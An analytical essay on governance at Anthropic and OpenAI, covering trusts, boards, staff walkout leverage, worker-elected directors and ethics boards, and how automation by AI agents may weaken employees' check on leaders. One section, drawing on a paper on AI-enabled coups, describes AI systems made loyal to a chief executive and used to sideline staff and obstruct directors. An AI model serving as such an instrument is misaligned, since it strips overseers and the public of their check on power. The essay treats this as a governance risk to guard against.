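In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The October 2024 version of its scaling policy had required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to give their opinion. Nothing in the trust's published design required them to make that opinion public, so outsiders could learn whether they supported the change, opposed it or gave no advice only if the trustees or Anthropic chose to say. The trust gained the right to a majority of the board that same month, so its views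 on later changes should carry more weight.

As a listed company, Anthropic must now tell investors if it loses its chief executive or a director, but the trustees could decline to comment.

### Who answers to whom

Anthropic's listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and mission, because they now need to own $2 million of its shares rather than 2%. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at the offer price. A 2% stake would cost about $28 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A rich individual or a small pension fund could now bring a case that only a handful of very large investors could have brought before.

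OpenAI's company is still unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2% stake to sue. The Foundation easily meets that threshold, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, so two attorneys general can act for the public. Nobody has an equivalent right to sue Anthropic's trustees on the public's behalf. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them, but Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Someone else must therefore have authority to enforce it, and the agreement that would identify them was still private in October.

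| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, December 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who can remove those people? | A majority of the same directors | The Foundation's board, with nine of the same people on it | The trust, for four directors; the founders, for three |
| Who can sue? | Two attorneys general; directors, as the only members | Two attorneys general; company shareholders with 2% | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
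| How can staff reach the board? | Private approaches to directors | A hotline; quarterly summaries of safety reports to the company's directors | An internal process with a route to the board; the same quarterly summaries |
| Who has a right to reasons for a dismissal? | An attorney general who asked | An attorney general who asked | Nobody automatically; shareholders can seek board records |

OpenAI's staff have no formal right to choose or remove a director of either board. They also have no right to be consulted before the board dismisses or appoints a chief executive, or to be told its reasons afterwards. The memorandum mentions the jobs that OpenAI brings to California and lets the Foundation request employees' help, but it gives employees no role in governance. They can use the reporting channels that SB 53 requires, but neither the memorandum nor that law obliges the safety committee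 to reply to their reports. Summaries of the reports must go to the company's directors and, under the memorandum, should also reach Kolter. Christiano is the only Foundation director without a stated right to see them.

Anthropic's staff have slightly more power than OpenAI's, because Class E shares give them votes on a few matters, though not on electing directors or choosing the chief executive. Employees who own Class A shares can vote for three of the seven directors like other investors, but the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, could outvote all other shareholders combined. Staff have no vote on who becomes a trustee, and no right to an explanation of decisions made by the board, the founders or the trust.

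## Should staff have a formal say, and will their leverage last?

OpenAI's staff had no formal say over who ran the lab when they overturned the CEO's dismissal by threatening to leave. A lab could respond by giving employees a recognised role in such decisions, as an alternative to threatening to leave, or by preparing its board to withstand a walkout. The choice depends partly on how long staff will keep this leverage, which may shrink because AI agents now do some of the work that made OpenAI's researchers so hard to replace.

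### Staff as a check on a lab

Employees often learn of a danger before directors or regulators do. Outside directors work part-time and mostly see what managers show them, while a researcher may have run the test that failed. In 2023, much of the OpenAI board's most detailed evidence about Altman came from two executives who worked with him. Two OpenAI employees also reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident.

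Employees can also act without a court or a regulator. An attorney general may need months to investigate, but an engineer who refuses to remove a safeguard delays the project the same day. This matters most when a lab's leaders want to do something harmful and the directors either agree or don't know about it.

The most obvious objection to giving staff a formal say is that they have a financial stake in the outcome. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion after the company's share sale. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. An investor with that much equity would not be a neutral judge of whether the company should delay a profitable product, and an employee with the same stake is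 not obviously more neutral.

Critics can also object that the public did not choose these employees, though it did not choose OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's trustees either. However, a charity's directors owe a legal duty to its mission, and an attorney general can take them to court over it, while an employee who signs a letter may lawfully consider only their own finances. Employees are also probably more enthusiastic about a lab's plans than the public is, because labs select their own staff and people who think a lab should not build advanced AI seldom apply.

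Staff may also follow a popular leader. Google's employees limited what their managers could do when they refused to work on drone footage, but OpenAI's employees, whatever their motives, removed a limit on Altman when they refused to work without him. Bargaining power works equally well for either purpose, so anyone who argues for giving employees more of it has to explain why they would use it to restrain a chief executive rather than to protect one.

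### Can a board stay independent if its staff can leave?

An independent board can do what the mission requires even when powerful people object. A credible threat of a walkout makes this harder because it changes what the mission requires. If directors know that a dismissal will cause most of the staff to leave, they have to count that loss as harm to the mission.

Suppose the directors could measure every outcome by its effect on the mission. A dismissal that the staff accept benefits the mission by G, and one that makes them leave harms it by L. If the chance of a walkout is p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is less than G / (G + L). If G is 10 and L is 90, the directors should go ahead only if they think the chance of a walkout is below 10%. If G is still 10 but L is 30, they can accept any chance below 25%.

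The example shows why the staff's veto is not absolute. A board can still make decisions that employees dislike but would not resign over. It can also dismiss the chief executive despite a likely walkout if keeping them would be even worse. The veto is strongest when the lab is valuable, the case for dismissal is good but not overwhelming, and the staff are attached to the chief executive, as is true in a great many disputes about a successful one.

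Boards of other organisations also depend on their staff. A hospital's trustees cannot provide surgery if the surgeons resign, and few people would say that this makes the trustees a sham. If surgeons leave after hearing an honest explanation, the trustees may even learn from it that they have made a mistake. The comparison is less reassuring when the chief executive under review can organise the walkout, or when employees would lose large sums of money unless the chief executive returned, because the board then depends on the person it is supposed to supervise.

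OpenAI's staff also demanded that the directors resign, which goes beyond vetoing a decision. Later directors know this and may avoid raising a concern that could lead to the same confrontation. This effect would be very hard for outsiders to detect, because a board that quietly decides against a dismissal usually leaves no public evidence.

Even when its staff can leave, a mission-bound board can therefore remain independent on most matters, but probably not when dismissing a popular chief executive, unless it can lower p or L. Most proposed remedies would lower p.

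### Employee-elected directors

If employees could elect some directors, they would have a lawful way to influence the board before a crisis. The other directors would also have a better idea of what the staff would tolerate, which OpenAI's board badly misjudged in 2023.

Germany has required worker-elected directors at many companies since the early 1950s. They sit on the supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives. Companies with 501 to 2,000 employees must give workers a third of the seats. In larger companies, workers generally elect half the board, but the chair, who usually represents shareholders, can break ties.

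*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses a change in German law to measure some effects of giving workers board seats. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers. The reform ended this requirement for new corporations with 500 employees or fewer, while existing ones had to keep their worker directors. The paper compares corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. Because the founding date determined which rule applied, the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

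Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. Companies that had them paid comparable employees an estimated 0.4% to 2.3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Workers also did not capture a larger share of what their companies produced. Investment did not suffer, although some economists had predicted it would, and these companies had, if anything, more buildings and equipment. Employees left at about the same rate.

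If a voice on the board made workers less inclined to leave, companies with worker directors should have lost fewer people each year. Jäger and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Ordinary resignations differ from a coordinated walkout, but a lab should not assume that two elected directors would have stopped the letter of November 2023.

The study is evidence against the fear that employees would use board seats mainly to raise their own pay or deprive the company of investment. It also suggests that giving workers a minority of seats may change little. The economists point out that owners always keep the majority, that the supervisory board doesn't set wages directly, and that worker directors owe their legal duty to the company and tend to be moderate. Most companies in the sample had fewer than 500 employees, and few were publicly traded. The study did not measure whether worker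 directors made boards better at judging executives or keeping to a public mission.

Even a minority of directors can decide a vote on a divided board. If two employee-elected directors had joined OpenAI's six in 2023, removing Altman and Brockman from the board would have taken five votes of eight. The four directors who wanted to act would have needed at least one of the new members. They would have had to persuade a staff representative privately before making their case publicly to 770 people, and to trust that representative not to warn Altman.

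At Anthropic, the trust elects four directors and the founders choose three. If staff elected two more, neither group would have a majority of the nine. The trust's directors would need one staff-elected director's vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders' directors would need both to outvote the trust's. When those two groups disagreed, employees' representatives could decide whether he stayed, even though the trust exists partly to keep that decision away from people with equity.

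This conflict of interest is the main objection to employee-elected directors at a mission-bound lab. German worker directors protect a company that their colleagues also want to protect, but a charity's directors may have to sacrifice the company's value for the charity's mission. A lab could require elected directors to sell their equity or to abstain when money and mission conflict. But the colleagues who elected them would still own equity, and directors who abstained would have no vote on many of the most important decisions.

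### Internal auditors and ethics boards

Internal auditors could have given the 2023 directors better evidence. These employees check whether a company follows its own rules, and they normally report to the board as well as to management. An auditor could have compared Altman's statements about safety reviews with the review committee's records, and the directors could have cited the audit without exposing Murati.

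In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company because they get most of their information from management. They think internal auditors can be that ally. They also propose an ethics board of advisers who could review risks, oversee releases and receive staff complaints. The ethics board could take a complaint to the directors, preferably to a risk committee, and advise the employee on getting legal help. Staff could trust the ethics board more than an ordinary department if it were independent of management. Sensitive information would stay within the company or with people bound to it by contract.

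Schuett and colleagues call an ethics board's role with whistleblowers "very promising" but warn that it could easily make things worse. Employees have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member needs experience with whistleblowers. If a company already has internal auditors, an ethics board that reviews its risk management adds relatively little.

The main objection to relying on an ethics board is that it usually cannot force the directors to do anything. In 2022, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members then resigned. Like OpenAI's staff, they could do little more than leave. In 2019, Google closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members.

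Internal auditors have a different weakness in that they depend on management for access and often for their careers. They are also better at checking records than at judging character. An auditor can find out whether a committee approved a model, but not what Altman privately told one director about another.

In the dispute of October 2026, the three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety and mission bodies, but the company answered instead. Setting up an ethics board or audit team is therefore not enough. If employees are expected to trust it, it should have the right to reply for itself and to tell the directors if managers interfere.

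### Written reasons for the staff

A lab could also promise to give all employees written reasons whenever its board dismisses the chief executive. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had never provided written evidence. Such a rule would have required the directors to work out, before they acted, what they could say, and the chief executive would have known in advance to expect an explanation.

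Existing employment law is little help as a model. Section 92 of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 gives many dismissed employees the right to written reasons within 14 days of asking, but it gives their colleagues no such right. Fourteen days would also have been far too long at OpenAI, where the staff letter appeared within three days of the dismissal. A useful rule would probably need a deadline of about 24 hours.

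The rule would also have to specify what the statement contains, or directors could comply by writing only that they had lost confidence in the chief executive. It could require the statement to describe at least one provable incident, and require an outside review of anything withheld.

The main objection is that a statement to several thousand employees is effectively public. It would endanger confidential sources, and a board with a sound case built on private complaints might be unable to publish any of it within a day. An exception to protect sources would be necessary, but directors with a weak case could abuse it. Asking the outside reviewer to confirm within a few weeks that the exception was justified would limit abuse, but staff would remain uncertain until then.

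### Preparing to dismiss a chief executive

Foley & Lardner compares governing a company in a crisis to chess, because directors have to think several moves ahead. They need to predict how the chief executive, employees and investors will react, and how employees and investors will respond to each other. OpenAI announced its chief executive's dismissal on a Friday, which companies often do to limit attention. The firm notes that this backfired, because it was a slow news day before a holiday week and OpenAI became the main story.

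A better-prepared board would start by hiring its own lawyers. The company's lawyers work with the chief executive every day and may see the company's survival as their main responsibility. Independent counsel could have given the 2023 directors a prompt second opinion when, by Toner's account, a lawyer for OpenAI told them they had to resign.

They would also have someone check the evidence. Sutskever had verified little of his memo, and an outside investigator could have separated the claims that documents proved from those he had heard second-hand. A case with fewer allegations would have been easier to defend, even if it looked less alarming.

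The choice of successor matters as much as the evidence for the dismissal. A candidate who has agreed to take the job should know the reasons for the dismissal and be willing to defend it to staff. Ideally the successor should not also be the main witness, because someone who supplies the accusations and then gets the job has an interest in the result. Altman's supporters would have raised this objection to Murati. The directors should also have a written explanation ready, and plans to brief senior researchers and the company's largest partners within the first few hours.

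This preparation would lower p, the chance of a walkout. The main objection is that it would also make a leak more likely, which is partly why the 2023 directors prepared so little.

Boards can reduce the problem by routinely doing much of the work that a dismissal requires. If directors always have their own lawyers, review the chief executive every year and keep a succession plan, doing so won't signal that a dismissal is near. Internal auditors who regularly check safety reviews would not attract attention by checking another one. Only the final decision, the explanation and the successor's agreement would need to stay secret, ideally for only a few days.

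Preparation cannot create support that doesn't exist. If the directors approach every plausible successor and all of them refuse, the board has learned that it will probably lose. That is disappointing, but it is much better to find out privately beforehand than in the press afterward.

### When AI can do the work

Refusing to cooperate gives staff leverage only as long as a lab needs their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument, about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or walk out, and leaders have to take this into account. If AI systems can do the same jobs, leaders need to persuade fewer people, and they may also be able to make the systems loyal to themselves.

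The argument applies readily to an AI lab, though a boardroom dispute is much less serious than a coup. If agents could carry out a lab's research and keep its products running, a walkout would do little damage and L would fall towards zero. A board could then dismiss a popular chief executive without worrying much about the staff letter.

If AI agents took over work that employees now do, the advantage would go to whoever controls the agents. That would probably be the chief executive, whose team normally runs the lab's computers, rather than the board. A chief executive with obedient agents could ignore employees who object to a dangerous project, and might also be able to obstruct the directors. The board would also lose potential witnesses, because fewer people would be present when something went wrong. Logs of the agents' work could partly make up for this if auditors had access that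 the chief executive could not cut off.

Formal rights could also lose value as labs automate. A small staff could still elect a third of the directors, but the chief executive would have more influence over who those few voters were. Employees who want lasting protections therefore have a reason to negotiate them while a walkout would still hurt the lab.

### How much can agents do now?

In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

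This is rapid progress, but the figure covers only tasks that people chose to give to agents, so it does not mean that OpenAI's researchers have lost 46% of their bargaining power. OpenAI also acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing suitable ones.

Research projects also consist of many tasks that depend on one another. If a project needs ten of these two-to-four-hour tasks and an agent has a 46% chance of finishing each one, its chance of finishing all ten without help is 0.46^10, or about 0.04%. Real agents can try again after a failure, so their odds would be better, but a lab that lost its staff would have nobody to notice which attempts had failed or decide what to do next.

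The tasks that still need people may be the ones whose loss would hurt a lab most in a walkout. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, the writing of software that runs finished models for users. If the engineers who do that work left, a lab could struggle to repair a service with millions of customers.

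Agents can even raise the value of an individual researcher for a while. The Rundown AI reports that agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If a researcher directs that work well, a lab that loses the researcher also loses much of what the agents could have done. But that figure measures running time, which is a poor guide to useful output, and the people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

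Employees' advantage may not last. Interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Respondents presumably assumed they would keep their own jobs, but the result suggests that many already see agents as partial substitutes for colleagues.

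Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It counts Claude as leading when Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. This measure differs from OpenAI's and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but it also suggests that AI is doing more of the research work.

Employees will probably lose leverage unevenly. If AI agents eventually allow a lab with 4,500 employees to operate with only 450, those 450 could still stop the work by leaving, but the other 4,050 could do little more than embarrass the lab by leaving. A chief executive, or a board trying to replace one, would then need the loyalty of a much smaller group. The staff as a whole could lose most of its leverage well before agents can do every job.

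Researchers who quit lose access to their employer's unreleased agents, which makes starting a new company less attractive. They lose less by moving to a competitor with similar agents, which could help them rebuild their work faster. A threatened walkout in 2026 would therefore be most credible if another leading lab were willing to hire the staff.

### Larger workforces and shares that staff can sell

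Growth has made a mass resignation threat like the one at OpenAI in 2023 harder to organise. OpenAI had nearly six times as many employees by early 2026, and many of the newer ones have never met the people they would be following if they quit. A competitor could hardly promise all of them jobs over a weekend, as Microsoft did in 2023. But a lab may need only a few hundred specialists to keep improving its models, and a competitor could still offer them jobs.

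Shares that employees can freely sell have mixed effects. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a tender offer that seemed to depend on Altman's return. Employees with listed shares do not have to wait for an organised sale, and those who have already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign on principle. Employees who have sold most of their stock also have less reason to defend its price.

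After a listing, employees who keep their shares can see within minutes what a board's decision costs them. If Anthropic's employees still held $232 billion of stock and the price fell 10% after a dismissal, they would lose an average of about $4.4 million each on paper. The same would happen if directors delayed an important product for safety reasons. A listing could therefore give staff a financial reason to resist many more board decisions, though they would not face a deadline like the one that made the 2023 tender so urgent.

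Anthropic's employees are still between these two positions. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), only about 7% of the total. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders had billions of shares locked up, having agreed not to sell for a time. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, a fall of about a fifth, while locked-up holders were unable to sell. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave, which will be better tested when the restrictions end.

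OpenAI remains private, but its staff have had more chances to sell their shares. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the summer of 2026. In the latest sale, OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in investors such as Thrive Capital.

When OpenAI is the buyer in a share sale, a board that dismissed the chief executive partway through could promise to complete the sale at the agreed price. The 2023 directors could not do this because the money was Thrive's. The promise would remove one strong reason for employees to demand the chief executive's return. It could also be very expensive, since OpenAI might be paying $7 billion for shares that had just lost much of their value, and the directors would have to justify spending the mission's money that way.
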